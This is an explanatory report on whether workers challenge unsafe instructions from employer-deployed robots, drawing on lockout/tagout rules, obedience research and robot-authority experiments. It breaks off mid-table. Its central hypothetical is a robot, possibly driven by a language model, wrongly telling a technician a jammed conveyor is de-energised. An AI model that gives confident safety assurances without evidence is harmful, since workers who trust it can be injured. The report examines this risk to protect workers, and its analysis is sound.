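# Do workers challenge unsafe instructions from robots their employer has deployed?

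## Robots that give safety instructions at work

An industrial robot is a machine that lifts, moves, welds or assembles things under the control of a program. For most of their history, employers kept these robots behind fences, and the people nearby had no reason to take instructions from them. Manufacturers now also build robots to work beside people, and language software lets a robot speak or display instructions. An employer can therefore use a robot to tell workers how to clear a blockage or whether a machine is safe to open, but the robot will sometimes be wrong.

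A worker's decision to object to a robot's unsafe instruction depends on her position at work as well as her opinion of robots. The employer that installed the robot also pays her, sets the pace of her work and can discipline her. Nobody appears to have published a study in which employees received an unsafe instruction about machinery from a robot that their own employer had deployed. This report therefore relies on related evidence from obedience experiments, studies of software that supervises people, field research on stopping work, surveys and employment law.

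*Compliance* means doing what the instruction asked, whatever the reason. *Deference* means following the instruction because of who or what gave it, without acting on one's own doubts. A worker can comply without deferring, for instance because she expects a written warning if she refuses. *Delegated authority* is the standing an instruction has because the employer put the robot or person in a position to give it. *Overtrust* means relying on a robot more than its reliability justifies. A worker can rely heavily on a robot without overtrusting it if the robot is reliable enough.

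### What the machines do today

A collaborative robot, or cobot, is an industrial robot designed to share a workspace with people. It is typically a single jointed arm on a base, and an employer can add a screen or loudspeaker that gives the worker her next step. *Collaborative robot lifting parts in an automotive and industrial supplier*, a case study by the European Union's workplace-safety agency, EU-OSHA, describes a fairly ordinary cobot in a Slovenian factory. The arm lifts parts of 2.5 to 3.5 kilograms, 600 to 700 times a day, and holds each one still while a worker inspects it. If the part passes, she directs the cobot to put it on a pallet. The arm follows fixed movement patterns and uses no artificial intelligence, so the worker gives the instructions to the machine.

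Employment conditions at that factory are more relevant to the question. The company made use of the cobot mandatory once it was fully running, and only experts may change its program. Some workers were afraid of the arm at first. They later reported confidence in it, which interviewees attributed mostly to working with it, and the company had recorded no incidents. At most five people at the company were interviewed, so this is largely the company's own account. Still, well-founded confidence in the arm's movements could plausibly extend to instructions on its screen, for which the machine has no such safety record. EU-OSHA warns that excessive trust can lead to "automation complacency", in which people stop checking what a machine does.

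Mobile robots come closer to giving safety information. The Korean firm Intellivix showed Argos, a four-legged patrol robot with thermal, gas and sound sensors, at an exhibition near Seoul in October 2026. *인텔리빅스, 산업AI EXPO서 사족보행 순찰로봇 '아르고스' 시연* (Lee, 2026) reports the company's account that a vision-language model, software that describes images in ordinary language, analyses what workers are doing and describes dangerous situations. The descriptions are used for safety monitoring, and managers can send the robot to check an area by voice command. *Robots Sound Fire Alarms and Airbags Prevent Falls* (Cedar News, 2026) describes another four-legged robot that spots smoke on a construction site, announces a fire in a loud voice and relays its location. This was apparently a demonstration at an event that seven Korean public institutions organised.

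Both machines issue warnings, but a false all-clear is more dangerous than a false warning. A false fire alarm wastes a few minutes of work, while a worker who is wrongly told that a machine is shut off can lose a hand.

Robots already give safety instructions on a large scale to people who are not employees. Reuters' *China puts robocops on traffic duty, minus the arrest powers* (2026) reported that 15 robots from the company SUPCON have watched intersections in Hangzhou since May and warned e-bike riders without helmets. SUPCON says the robots have given more than 170,000 warnings and that monthly cases of helmetless riding and of vehicles crossing stop lines have fallen by over 40%, but Reuters could not verify either figure. Even if the figures are right, they are weak evidence of how factory workers would respond, because a rider who ignores the robot does not put her job at risk.

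Humanoid robots have two arms and roughly human proportions so that they fit into spaces built for people. Some use language models, programs trained on large amounts of text to produce plausible sentences, so that people can make spoken requests and hear answers. These models can produce a confident sentence about the state of a machine without a sensor reading to support it.

Sellers (2026), in *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs*, reported in October that humanoid shipments had quadrupled during the year but that most of the machines were still in laboratories and showrooms. Those in factories mainly move parts. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* describes a Chinese bearing maker, ZhaoFeng Mechanical, where 15 humanoids serve 15 workstations and take 35 to 40 seconds for a loading cycle that a skilled worker completes in about 15 seconds. The robot maker Hexagon says its AEON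 humanoid has begun production tasks at BMW's Leipzig plant, with regular use targeted for the end of 2026 (eWeek, *Volvo’s Humanoid Robots Get Their First Factory Assignment Ahead of 2027 Pilot*). Agility Robotics, which makes the Digit humanoid, cites more than 65,000 hours of real-world operation and names Toyota and the logistics company GXO among its customers (Under30CEO, *Humanoid Robots Head to the Factory Floor at AGCO*). The newest Digit's safety function keeps it out of people's way by detecting a person nearby and then steering clear, stopping or sitting down (Focus.ua, *Съеживается от страха при виде людей*).

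The larger numbers are for planned deployments. Volvo Cars is training AEON robots in Ghent to place components into two fixtures. This work is still training and validation, according to Potter's *Volvo Says Humanoid Robots Will Work Alongside Line Workers*, with a pilot due in the first half of 2027 and production use in the middle of that year. The farm-equipment maker AGCO expects to begin a Digit pilot in Kansas in 2027. GXO may deploy up to 1,000 Apollo humanoids in its warehouses over four years, but only if trials succeed, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026).

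None of these accounts describes a robot that tells employees how to deal with a hazard. The documented uses are lifting, sorting and patrolling, and on present evidence, a robot that tells a technician a machine is safe would go beyond them. Such robots may still exist, because the accounts come from trade news and company announcements, and a factory that added a spoken prompt to a cobot would be unlikely to issue a press release about it.

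### Lockout/tagout and the jammed conveyor

Lockout/tagout is the procedure that keeps a machine from starting while someone is working inside it. The worker isolates the machine from its energy sources and puts a lock, or a warning tag if a lock can't be used, on the switches and valves that isolate it. In the United States, *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)*, a standard from the federal workplace-safety regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), sets out the steps, and their order matters. The worker must know what kinds of energy the machine uses and how to control them before anyone turns it off. She shuts it down, operates every isolating device and puts her lock on each one. Then she releases or restrains any stored energy, and before she starts the job she verifies that the machine is isolated and de-energized.

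Releasing stored energy is a separate step from cutting the power. The Texas Department of Insurance warns in its safety guidance that all equipment can store energy after the power source is off. On a conveyor, that energy could be in a belt under tension, or in a load on a slope that will slide as soon as the jam gives way.

In the case considered here, a technician comes to clear a carton that has jammed a conveyor. A robot her employer has deployed on the line tells her that the conveyor is de-energised and asks her to reach in, but nobody has applied a lock.

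The robot might be wrong for mundane reasons. For example, its software might read "stopped" from the conveyor's controller and interpret that as "de-energised". A stopped conveyor may be waiting for a sensor to clear, in which case pulling out the carton restarts it. Under OSHA's definitions, an energy isolating device must physically prevent energy from getting through. Push buttons, selector switches and other control circuits do not count because they only signal the machine to stop.

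The instruction would be unacceptable even if the conveyor had no power. OSHA counts unjamming as servicing where the machine could start unexpectedly, and the standard applies even during production if the worker has to put part of her body into the danger zone. Only the authorised employees who do the servicing may apply the lock, and they must verify the isolation themselves, so a robot's statement can't replace either step. When a crew works under a group lockout, with one lead employee responsible for the others, each authorised member keeps the right to check. OSHA (1999) told employers that they must inform these workers of that right and let them use it. *Authorized employees must have the opportunity to verify energy isolation* (2002), an OSHA letter to a power company, confirmed this. The technician who asks for a lock is therefore asking her employer to do what the rules already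 require.

The standard exempts minor servicing that is routine, repetitive and integral to production, provided that some other measure protects the worker effectively. A technician who clears small jams all day under that exemption may assume it also covers the jam the robot asks them to clear. In the conveyor case it does not, because no such protection is in place.

Workers skip lockout even when no robot tells them to, but it is hard to tell how often from enforcement figures. Lockout/tagout was OSHA's third most-cited standard in fiscal 2026, with 1,863 violations in the preliminary count reported in Occupational Health & Safety's *OSHA Releases Top 10 Most-Cited Workplace Safety Standards* (2026). However, *Lockout/Tagout's Evidence Gap* (2026), an analysis in the same magazine, attributes over 70% of such violations to missing paperwork rather than missing locks, so the count is a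 poor measure of how often people work on machines that are still powered.

The clear distinction between a lock and a control signal may also change. OSHA (2019) asked industry under what conditions control-circuit devices could safely control hazardous energy, and whether new robots called for changes to the standard. According to Safety+Health's *Trump administration issues latest regulatory agenda* (2026), the agency planned to publish a proposed update by November 2026 that would probably cover computer-based controls. Today the technician can see for herself that a padlock is missing. If a future rule accepts some electronic form of isolation, she could lose that evidence, which is the simplest she has, and would probably have to read the safety controller's state off a display, perhaps the robot's own.

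### Where a challenge can fail

Before the technician objects, four things have to go right.

A worker can challenge an unsafe instruction only if she notices the error. A paused conveyor looks the same as an isolated one from where she stands, and she will notice a missing lock only if she expects one. OSHA requires employers to train authorised employees to recognise hazardous energy sources, but employees who just operate the machine need only be taught the purpose and use of the energy control procedure. An operator who is helping out may therefore not notice anything wrong.

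She has to trust her own judgement over the robot's. Even after seeing that there is no lock, she may suppose that the robot has data she lacks, or that an engineer has changed the procedure and nobody told her. Both thoughts are reasonable, because a robot connected to the controller often would have better information than she does, and its delegated authority gives her some reason to think that a competent person approved what it says. Overtrust is harmful here if it makes her defer to the robot, and earlier if she has stopped looking for locks because the robot has always been right.

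A technician will challenge the robot only if she thinks she can accept the consequences. Stopping the line delays work, and under production pressure (targets, pace or deadlines that make stopping work against the worker's interests) someone will ask who stopped it. She may also expect retaliation, meaning dismissal, discipline or other harm for raising a concern or refusing the work. So she may not object even when she is certain that the robot is wrong.

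The worker also needs a way to object. Telling a robot "there's no lock on this" achieves nothing unless its makers built it to handle objections or the message reaches a person who can act. In the Slovenian factory, workers report near misses and accidents through an online platform that forwards the reports to their supervisors, and they raise other concerns by talking to supervisors. That works if the supervisor is around and receptive. EU-OSHA also recorded a language barrier among operators there, which is an obstacle on a night shift with nobody to translate.

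A technician who puts her hand in the conveyor when a robot tells her to may have missed the danger, believed the robot, feared her boss or had nobody to tell. An observer who records only that she complied can't tell which. Each failure has a different remedy, and better hazard training does very little for a technician who already knows the conveyor is live.

### Forms of challenge

A worker can object in several ways, which carry different risks for her. The mildest is to ask a question, such as "Where is the lock?", which neither refuses the job nor accuses anyone. But if only the robot answers, it may just repeat its assurance. She can also report the problem to a supervisor or safety officer. This is a form of what researchers call safety voice, which means speaking up about a hazard to someone who could act on it. A report may prevent a later injury, but it doesn't protect her if she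 files it after reaching into the machine.

A worker can go further and refuse to do the task, and the law gives her some protection for this in some circumstances. She can also stop the job for everyone. Many employers grant this power on paper as stop-work authority, which lets any worker halt a job she believes is unsafe.

The technician may also quietly work around the instruction. She walks to the disconnect switch, fits her own lock, checks that the conveyor has no power, clears the carton and tells nobody. This protects her properly and avoids a confrontation, but the robot will give the same instruction to the next shift because nobody who could correct it has learned of the error. Workarounds also make research harder to interpret, because researchers counting refusals would class her as compliant and those counting injuries would find nothing wrong.

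### A decision rule, as an illustration

Simple arithmetic shows how trust and fear can lead to the same act. Suppose that the technician challenges the instruction when

p × H > D + q × S

In this inequality, p is her estimate of the chance of injury, H is what the injury would cost her, D is what the delay would cost her, q is the chance of a reprisal and S is what the reprisal would cost her. The left side is the expected cost of reaching in, and the right side is the expected cost of objecting. The numbers below are invented, with H at $500,000, D at $20 and S at $20,000.

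| Situation | p | q | Reaching in (p × H) | Objecting (D + q × S) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She fears a reprisal | 1/1,000 | 5% | $500 | $1,020 | complies |
| She fears it less | 1/1,000 | 1% | $500 | $220 | challenges |
| She fears it less but believes the robot | 1/5,000 | 1% | $100 | $220 | complies |

When the technician fears a reprisal, she knows the risk and complies anyway. When she believes the robot's assurance, her estimate of the danger, p, falls to a fifth, and a small fear of reprisal is then enough to keep her silent. Solving the rule for q, the chance of a reprisal, gives the break-even point, (p × H − D) / S. She stays silent once q exceeds 2.4% if p is 1 in 1,000, or 0.4% if p is 1 in 5,000. Trust and fear can therefore each produce compliance, and the more she believes the robot, the less intimidation it takes.

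In the rule, p is the chance of injury as she believes it to be, so the robot's assurance can lower p without making the conveyor any safer. If the true chance is still 1 in 1,000, she accepts an expected loss of $500 while thinking it is $100, so overtrust makes her underestimate the loss by $400. Some reduction in p may be reasonable, because a robot that is usually right gives her information. If live conveyors are rare, cutting p to a fifth is justified when the robot says "de-energised" about live conveyors only a fifth as often as it does about dead ones. Overtrust is any reduction beyond what the robot's reliability justifies.

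The four points of failure fit into the same formula. If she never notices the missing lock, her estimate of p is close to zero. Trusting the robot over herself also lowers that estimate. Whether she can accept the consequences of objecting depends on D, q and S, and if there is no way to object, D is in effect unlimited. A question might take ten seconds and offend nobody, so the rule predicts many more questions than refusals. The rule also assumes that objecting removes the danger, but a question does not if she hears the same assurance again and reaches in.

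The rule describes people's behavior poorly. A technician with a stalled line behind her rarely calculates anything, and hardly anyone can tell a risk of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 5,000 by feel. Habit probably decides many cases. If she has cleared a hundred jams without a lock and never been hurt, she reaches in before she thinks about the risk. Embarrassment also matters, and it has no obvious dollar value. Some people would rather take a small risk of injuring a hand than hold up the line in front of colleagues and turn out to be wrong. The rule also leaves out the danger to other people. A worker who would risk her own safety may well speak up when an apprentice's hand is in the machine.

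## Obedience to human superiors when an order looks dangerous

Psychologists have measured how people respond to harmful orders from human superiors since the early 1960s, and their results give a baseline for judging obedience to robots. If half of a factory's workers would follow a bad order from a foreman, and half would follow the same order from a robot, then they are no more likely to obey a robot than a person. The best-known experiments are an imperfect match for the conveyor case, because participants who obeyed put somebody else in danger, while the technician would be risking her own hand.

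### Milgram's procedure

Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale University, ran his obedience experiments between August 1961 and May 1962. He recruited members of the public for what he described as a study of learning. Each volunteer became the "teacher" and read out word pairs to a "learner", who was an actor. Whenever the learner made a mistake, the experimenter told the teacher to give him an electric shock by pressing the next in a row of 30 switches, labelled in 15-volt steps up to 450 volts. The learner received no shocks, but in the standard version the teacher could hear him cry out from the next room.

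If the teacher hesitated, the experimenter had four scripted prods to use in order: "Please continue", "The experiment requires that you continue", "It is absolutely essential that you continue" and "You have no other choice, you must go on". Grzyb and Dolinski (2025) explain in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* that the first three prods generally worked, while the fourth, the only outright command, always led to refusal.

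This pattern poses a problem for Milgram's theory. He thought that people under authority could enter an "agentic state", in which they see themselves as carrying out someone else's wishes and no longer feel fully responsible. Critics argue that a person in that state should obey a clear order at least as readily as a request. Grzyb and Dolinski reply that a polite request from a superior can function as an order, and that the fourth prod broke the experimenter's promise that participants could leave at any time. Their reply is plausible, though it makes the theory harder to test. On either reading, a polite robot could still persuade workers to comply.

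Tape recordings show that the experimenter often went beyond the four scripted prods, so some of the obedience probably came from his persistence as well as his position.

### What raised and lowered obedience

Milgram's most famous result is that 25 of 40 participants in the standard version went to 450 volts, but he ran 23 versions and the results varied widely. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined 21 of them, leaving out two in which going to 450 volts meant disobeying the experimenter. Of the 740 participants, 323 (43.6%) gave the maximum shock. The table shows the counts for some of the versions.

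| Version | Reached 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Standard: experimenter present, learner audible in the next room | 25 of 40 (62.5%) |
| Someone else pressed the switches while the participant read the words | 37 of 40 (92.5%) |
| Two fellow teachers refused to go on | 4 of 40 (10%) |
| Two experimenters disagreed about whether to continue | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| Participant chose the shock level | 1 of 40 (2.5%) |
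| Experimenter left the participant to continue alone | 9 of 40 (22.5%) |
| Experimenter left recorded instructions | 15 of 40 (37.5%) |
| Experimenter left and put another "volunteer" in charge | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| Experimenter left and another "volunteer" merely suggested shock levels | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| Learner was the participant's friend or relative | 3 of 20 (15%) |

Several versions changed more than one feature, so Haslam and colleagues used logistic regression to estimate how each feature changes the odds of full obedience (the number who obey divided by the number who don't) when the others stay the same.

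Obedience depended most on whether someone explicitly told participants to increase the shocks. When nobody did, 12% reached the maximum, compared with 49% otherwise. The regression coefficient was −2.79, so removing the order multiplied the odds of obedience by about 0.06. Without an order, people rarely gave the maximum shock even when fellow teachers were pushing the level up. This makes a robot that says "reach in and remove the carton" different from one that displays "conveyor stopped", although a worker might treat the second message as permission.

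Distance had a smaller effect. When the experimenter was out of the room, 33% obeyed fully, against 46% when he stayed, and in the regression his absence cut the odds by about two-thirds. Whether a shop-floor robot is more like the present or the absent experimenter is unclear, because the robot stands beside the worker but the manager who has power over her may be in another building. Milgram's version with recorded instructions comes closest to this, and 15 of 40 people obeyed to the end. Only 9 of 40 did when the experimenter simply left, but with groups this small the difference could easily be due to chance.

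The evidence that legitimacy increases obedience is weaker than textbooks usually imply. Milgram repeated the experiment in a dingy office in Bridgeport, an industrial town, and 19 of 40 participants still went to 450 volts. Across all 21 versions, the prestige of the setting had no reliable effect. With the other features controlled for, obedience was higher when an apparent fellow volunteer was in charge. Haslam and colleagues rightly warn that this result may be unreliable. Only 40 people took part in the two versions with a volunteer in charge, and the experimenter was absent from both, so there was very little data to separate the effect of the volunteer from that of the experimenter's absence.

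Those two versions still come close to testing delegated authority. When the experimenter gave the volunteer the power to set the shocks, 11 of 20 participants obeyed to the end, compared with 4 of 20 when the volunteer only made suggestions. An ordinary person with no expertise could apparently gain some authority from the scientist who left him in charge, much as a robot might from an employer. But the second version also lacked a direct order, which Haslam and colleagues think probably explains its low rate of obedience.

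Two other results apply fairly naturally to a factory. Participants were most obedient when someone else pressed the switches, so a technician may be more likely to go along with a robot's unsafe instruction when he passes it on to an apprentice to carry out. Obedience fell sharply when two fellow teachers refused to continue. A worker who sees colleagues reject a robot's instruction should therefore find it much easier to reject it herself.

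### Replications in Poland

Ethics committees would no longer approve Milgram's full procedure. Researchers now generally use a shorter version, devised by Jerry Burger and published in 2009, which stops at the tenth switch, labelled 150 volts. Grzyb and Dolinski recruited 80 people through a website for those looking for extra work and paid them just over $20. They told participants at least three times that they could withdraw and keep the money. In the standard condition, 36 of 40 still pressed all ten switches.

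In the other condition, participants spent about eight minutes teaching the learner his syllables before testing him, and 31 of 40 went to the end. The difference between the conditions could be due to chance (p = 0.13). But the experimenter had to use his prods more often with these participants, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.025). Getting to know the learner seems to have made people more reluctant, but it is uncertain whether it made them more likely to refuse.

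Other experiments by the same research group suggest that the result doesn't depend on the experiment looking scientific. *Doubting the power of prestige* (Grzyb, Doliński and colleagues, 2025) found no significant change in obedience when a small device connected to a computer replaced the large shock machine, when the setting wasn't a university, or when the purpose was marketing rather than science. The marketing result is useful here because a factory's purposes are also commercial. *Female leaders command equal obedience in a modern replication* (Petrova, 2026) describes an experiment in which the same group tested 80 more volunteers, and 88% obeyed a female professor to the end while 90% obeyed a male one.

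These figures of around 90% are not comparable with Milgram's 43.6%, because the Polish experiments ended at 150 volts and some participants might well have refused at higher voltages. The experiments show that people still follow a professor's instructions to hurt someone, at least up to the point where the learner is crying out in pain.

### Whether participants believed the shocks were real

Milgram's results would mean less if his participants had guessed that nobody was being hurt. *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* (Perry, Brannigan and colleagues, 2019) reanalysed an unpublished study by Milgram's assistant, Taketo Murata, which compared participants' belief in the shocks with the voltages they gave. In 18 of the 23 versions, those who fully believed they were causing pain gave lower shocks on average than those who had doubts. *Unpublished data from Stanley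 Milgram's experiments cast doubt on his claims* (Dolan, 2019) reports that the team used 656 questionnaires and found believers two and a half times more likely to defy the experimenter. An earlier study of 91 recorded conversations found that most of the participants who obeyed justified continuing by saying they hadn't thought the learner was being harmed.

Participants gave these answers after the experiment, when someone who had gone to 450 volts had an obvious motive to say he never believed the shocks were real. In Scientific American's *Milgram’s Infamous Shock Studies Still Hold Lessons for Confronting Authoritarianism*, Laura Niemi, Edouard Machery and John Doris reject the sceptical reading outright. In their analysis of Milgram's data, participants overwhelmingly said they had believed in the shocks, and obedient and disobedient participants reported very similar levels of belief.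 Niemi and her colleagues also point to the distress visible on film, but this is not decisive, because people can show physical signs of stress even when a set-up is obviously fake, as Caspar (2021) notes in *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority*.

Caspar avoids the problem by using real shocks. Her volunteers work in pairs, each can see the other's hand twitch on a screen, and there is no cover story about what the button does. However, the shocks are only mildly painful, at a level the recipient has accepted beforehand. Of about 800 people she had tested in earlier studies, only 27 disobeyed her orders, 21 of them to spare the other person. This is strong evidence that volunteers will cause real but minor pain when told to, but it doesn't show what they would do if an order could cause serious injury.

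The dispute over Milgram's data may not be resolvable, but the sceptical reading is almost as worrying as the original one when applied to robots. A participant who assumed that a university would never let anyone be electrocuted resembles a technician who assumes that her employer would never install a robot that makes mistakes about live machinery. In the decision rule above, both have a low p, their own estimate of the chance of injury. The participant was right, but the technician could lose a hand if she is wrong.

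### Nurses and a telephoned overdose

In 1966 the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and colleagues published an experiment on nurses who did not know they were being studied. Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)* reports that a man calling himself Dr Smith telephoned 22 nurses on night duty, none of whom had met him. He asked each nurse to give a patient 20 milligrams of a drug called Astroten, whose label gave a maximum daily dose of 10. He said he was in a desperate hurry and would sign the authorisation when he arrived in about ten minutes. The hospital's rules forbade giving medication on a telephoned order, and the drug wasn't on the ward's stock list. The pills were inert, and a hidden observer stopped each nurse before any patient received one.

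Twenty-one of the 22 nurses went to give the drug. Only one asked who Dr Smith was and why he was on the ward.

Interviews afterwards showed that about half of the 21 nurses had not noticed that the dose was excessive. These nurses were not being submissive, because they had no doubts to suppress, and they would have needed a more conspicuous warning. The rest saw the dose but assumed that it must be safe, despite the label, because a doctor had ordered it. Similarly, a worker told to use a conveyor with a missing lock could fail to notice the problem, or could notice it and assume that the instruction must be safe.

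Hofling's team also described the situation to 33 nurses and nursing students at another hospital, and 31 said they would refuse. This group was mostly students, included none of the nurses tested, and had no impatient doctor on the phone, so the comparison can't show exactly how far people misjudge themselves. In a study by Mazzocco and colleagues (2025), described by Simply Psychology, 414 adults predicted responses to Milgram's experiment. They expected much less obedience than Milgram found, and less from themselves than from other people. Surveys that ask workers whether they would refuse a robot's dangerous instruction probably overstate refusal too, because people seem to underestimate their own obedience.

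Rank and Jacobson tried a similar call with 18 nurses eleven years after Hofling's study and got nearly the opposite result. The caller used the name of a real physician whom the nurses knew. He ordered an overdose of Valium, a familiar drug, and the nurses were free to consult colleagues. Only 2 of the 18 prepared to give it.

Both samples are small, but a fall from 21 of 22 to 2 of 18 is far too large to be chance. The cause is unclear because Rank and Jacobson changed the doctor, the drug and the access to colleagues all at once. Familiarity with the doctor seems the least likely cause. A known physician has more standing than a stranger on the telephone and can make a nurse's work unpleasant afterwards, so this change alone should have increased obedience, although it could have reduced it if nurses found it easier to question someone they knew. Knowledge of the drug is a more likely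 cause, because a nurse who knows what too much Valium does can recognise the danger without relying on the label. Colleagues could then confirm that she was right to worry. Milgram's version with two defiant teachers suggests that peers matter, although those peers openly refused, while the nurses' colleagues were only available to consult.

If this reading is right, workers in different parts of one factory could respond very differently to the same robot instruction. A maintenance technician who has seen a stopped belt restart, and who works beside other technicians, is in much the same position as Rank and Jacobson's nurses and may be more likely to challenge it. An operator alone on a night shift with an unfamiliar machine is closer to the position of Hofling's nurses and may be more likely to obey.

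Workers also need time to consult their colleagues. In *A grounded theory of the implementation of medical orders by clinical nurses*, nurses typically checked doctors' orders, often in pairs, but on busy wards they sometimes skipped the check and followed routine. An employer that relies on a second worker to catch a robot's mistakes may lose that protection when production is behind schedule.

### Speaking up to someone senior

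An authority gradient is a difference in rank or status that makes it harder for a junior person to challenge a senior one. Medical simulations let researchers measure its effects without endangering patients. In an experiment by Delaloye and colleagues (2020), which Simply Psychology summarises, 48 hospital teams treated a simulated child in an emergency. An actor playing a senior physician ordered the wrong drug for the child's heart rhythm, and 24 teams followed the order. Teams were more likely to obey when the actor behaved more hierarchically and when their members were poor at challenging one another. These are only associations, but they suggest that rank alone doesn't determine whether a team obeys, since every team faced a senior physician and half did not give the drug.

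In a study by Violato and colleagues (2022), 59 students training as paramedics or respiratory therapists watched an actor playing a senior anaesthesiologist repeatedly fail to get a breathing tube into a mannequin. Thirty-eight of them challenged him directly. Students whom the researchers had given a heavier mental load unexpectedly did so more often. The overall share, nearly two-thirds, is encouraging compared with Hofling's nurses. However, these students needed only to say something, which is easier than refusing an order, and they could see from the doctor's struggles that something was wrong.

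A student who said nothing in such an experiment may have been worried but afraid to speak, or may not have seen a problem. Noort, Reader and Gillespie studied this question in laboratory experiments that gave participants the chance to warn about a hazardous plank. The important comparison there is between people who feel concern and those who voice it. Assertiveness training might help those who are concerned but silent.

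Field evidence also indicates that hierarchy discourages people from speaking up about safety, but most of it is self-reported. Noort and colleagues (2019) reviewed 48 studies from healthcare, aviation, construction, mountaineering and high-risk sport, and collected 256 factors that might affect whether people speak up. Morrow and colleagues (2016) combined 11 interview-based studies of 504 healthcare workers and found that hierarchy and power differences made speaking up harder. People predict their own obedience badly, so the simulations are better evidence of how often people obey, while the interviews are more useful for explaining why someone kept quiet.

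### What is particular to a human superior

A human superior can be visibly annoyed by a refusal, and Milgram noticed that his participants dreaded seeming "arrogant, untoward, and rude" if they broke off to the experimenter's face. Grzyb and Dolinski cite an analysis that compared versions of his experiment. On average, 54.61% of participants went to the end in versions where stopping required an open clash with the experimenter, compared with 11.25% in versions where it didn't. Embarrassment is a plausible explanation, but in the versions without a clash the experimenter had probably also left or given no orders, so the figures can't isolate its effect. If embarrassment does explain much of the difference, people should find it easier to refuse a robot, which has no feelings to hurt, unless they would have to explain the refusal to a human supervisor soon afterwards.

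A superior at work is also someone the worker will meet again. Hofling's nurses had to work with doctors every night, whereas Milgram's participants never had to see the experimenter again. The nurses said that doctors often gave orders by telephone and became seriously annoyed when anyone refused. In the decision rule, the nurses therefore faced a larger S, the harm from a reprisal, than any laboratory volunteer, so laboratory experiments may understate the pressure on employees. However, Rank and Jacobson's nurses also had continuing relationships with doctors, and 16 of the 18 did not prepare the dose.

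Finally, a human superior can take the blame. Dr Smith promised to sign for the drug, which seems to put the responsibility on him, but nobody asked Hofling's nurses whether this had influenced them. Milgram did ask his participants to divide responsibility for the learner's suffering between themselves, the experimenter and the learner. Those who disobeyed held themselves mainly responsible, while those who obeyed to the end blamed the experimenter only slightly more than themselves. Milgram's theory of the agentic state would predict a larger gap, although the participants were judging themselves afterwards and might have felt differently while pressing the switches. Caspar's earlier experiments found that people felt less responsible when they gave real shocks under orders than when they chose freely.

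A robot can't sign an authorisation or answer questions at an inquiry. A worker who holds a robot responsible for an order is presumably relying on the employer that deployed it, and she may find that less reassuring than a doctor's promise to sign. Researchers have since replaced Milgram's experimenter with a robot, so the orders no longer come from a person but still have a human institution behind them.

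## Experiments that put a robot in charge

In experiments in Canada, the United States and Poland, a robot urged people to carry on with a task. The Canadian and American experiments suggest that people find it easier to refuse a robot than a human, although many participants still did what the robot asked. The Polish experiment, which stayed closer to Milgram's original, found no difference between obedience to a robot and obedience to a professor.

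### Renaming files for 80 minutes

*Placing robots in positions of authority* (Cormier, Newman and colleagues, 2013) tested obedience with a tedious task instead of Milgram's electric shocks. Participants at the University of Manitoba sat at a computer and changed the endings of file names from .jpg to .png, supposedly to produce data for a machine-learning system. The batches grew from 10 files to 5,000, and nobody told participants how many batches there were. Two of the researchers, James Young and Derek Cormier, describe the procedure in the World Economic Forum's *Can robots be managers, too?* (2014). Participants were told twice aloud and once in writing that they could leave whenever they felt they had given enough data.

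When a participant tried to leave, the experimenter gave up to four prods, starting with a polite request and ending with "The experiment requires that you continue." The prods restarted from the first each time the participant tried again. A session ended after 80 minutes or, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Study suggests that you will obey your future robot boss*, after five separate objections. The experimenter was a 27-year-old actor in a lab coat for half of the participants and a Nao robot for the other half. An operator in the next room secretly controlled the Nao, a humanoid 58 centimetres tall with a childlike voice.

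With the actor in charge, 86% of participants kept renaming files for the full 80 minutes, compared with 46% under the Nao. Most of those who gave up early had still obeyed for a good while, as Cormier told CTV News in *Would you take orders from a robot?*

Participants argued with the robot as if it were a person. They proposed compromises, and many pointed out that they were free to leave, but continued anyway. Some said afterwards that they had thought the robot might be broken, yet they had deferred to it and kept renaming files. A technician who suspects a fault in the robot on her line could also keep following its instructions.

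Haring, Satterfield and colleagues (2021) point out in *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* that the Manitoba participants also protested more often and sooner to the robot than to the actor. Workers may therefore be more willing to object to a robot's instructions than to a foreman's, although a protest alone does not protect them.

The cover story makes the 46% harder to interpret. The researchers told participants that they were helping the engineering department test a new robot with advanced artificial intelligence. Participants who thought the robot was a prototype had a reason to ignore it, but also a reason to stay and help with the test. The researchers noticed that participants sometimes attributed the robot's authority to a person, so some of those who stayed may have been obeying the university. Others may have stayed out of politeness; the university's news service joked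 in *Aye, robot* (UM Today, 2014) that the Canadian participants may not have wanted to seem rude.

The Manitoba group's later paper, *Please Continue, We Need More Data* (Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues, 2016), compared the Nao with a human and with robots that had different bodies. Obedience was 38% for a disc-shaped robot and 50% for a computer server fitted with lights and sound. The figures for the human (86%) and the Nao (46%) are identical to those of 2013, so they probably come from the same participants and shouldn't count as a replication.

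The researchers found no effect on obedience from the robot's body or from whether people thought it was acting on its own or under remote control. These null results are weak evidence. Geiskkovitch, Seo and Young had reported the same pattern from an earlier experiment in *Autonomy, Embodiment, and Obedience to Robots*, but that experiment divided only 32 participants among several robots, so it could reveal only very large effects.

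Both papers suggest that obedience may depend more on how much authority people think the robot has. That would matter in a factory, where an employer can give a robot authority simply by telling staff to follow it. However, a participant who has just spent 80 minutes renaming files for a robot may rate its authority highly because doing so helps explain why they obeyed.

### Robot coaches for students and cadets

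Haring's group used a harder task with a more plausible reason to continue. Participants searched grainy radar images for four types of hostile vehicle among similar-looking ones. They could practise for as long as they liked before a test with a pass mark of 850 points. After each image, a coach introduced as "Alex" told them how many vehicles they had found. After every 25 images, the computer showed an invented score that was always slightly above the pass mark.

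The first four times a participant pressed the button to move on to the test, the coach urged more practice. The fourth time, it said the participant's performance was "sufficient" but called further practice "absolutely essential". The fifth press ended the session, and there was no test. The score on the screen indicated that participants were ready, but the coach told them to keep going. This is a little like the conveyor case, in which the worker can see that the lock is missing but the robot tells her to go ahead.

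The first study included 60 civilians recruited at an American university. Each participant's coach was a human, a Nao or a Roomba (a disc-shaped robot vacuum cleaner) disguised with a printed shell and a camera. The second tested 91 cadets at the US Air Force Academy and added Baxter, a humanoid robot about six feet tall. The table shows how long participants kept practising, and how many more images they examined, after they first asked to stop.

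| Coach | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 21.5 minutes, 86 images | 27.6 minutes, 121 images |
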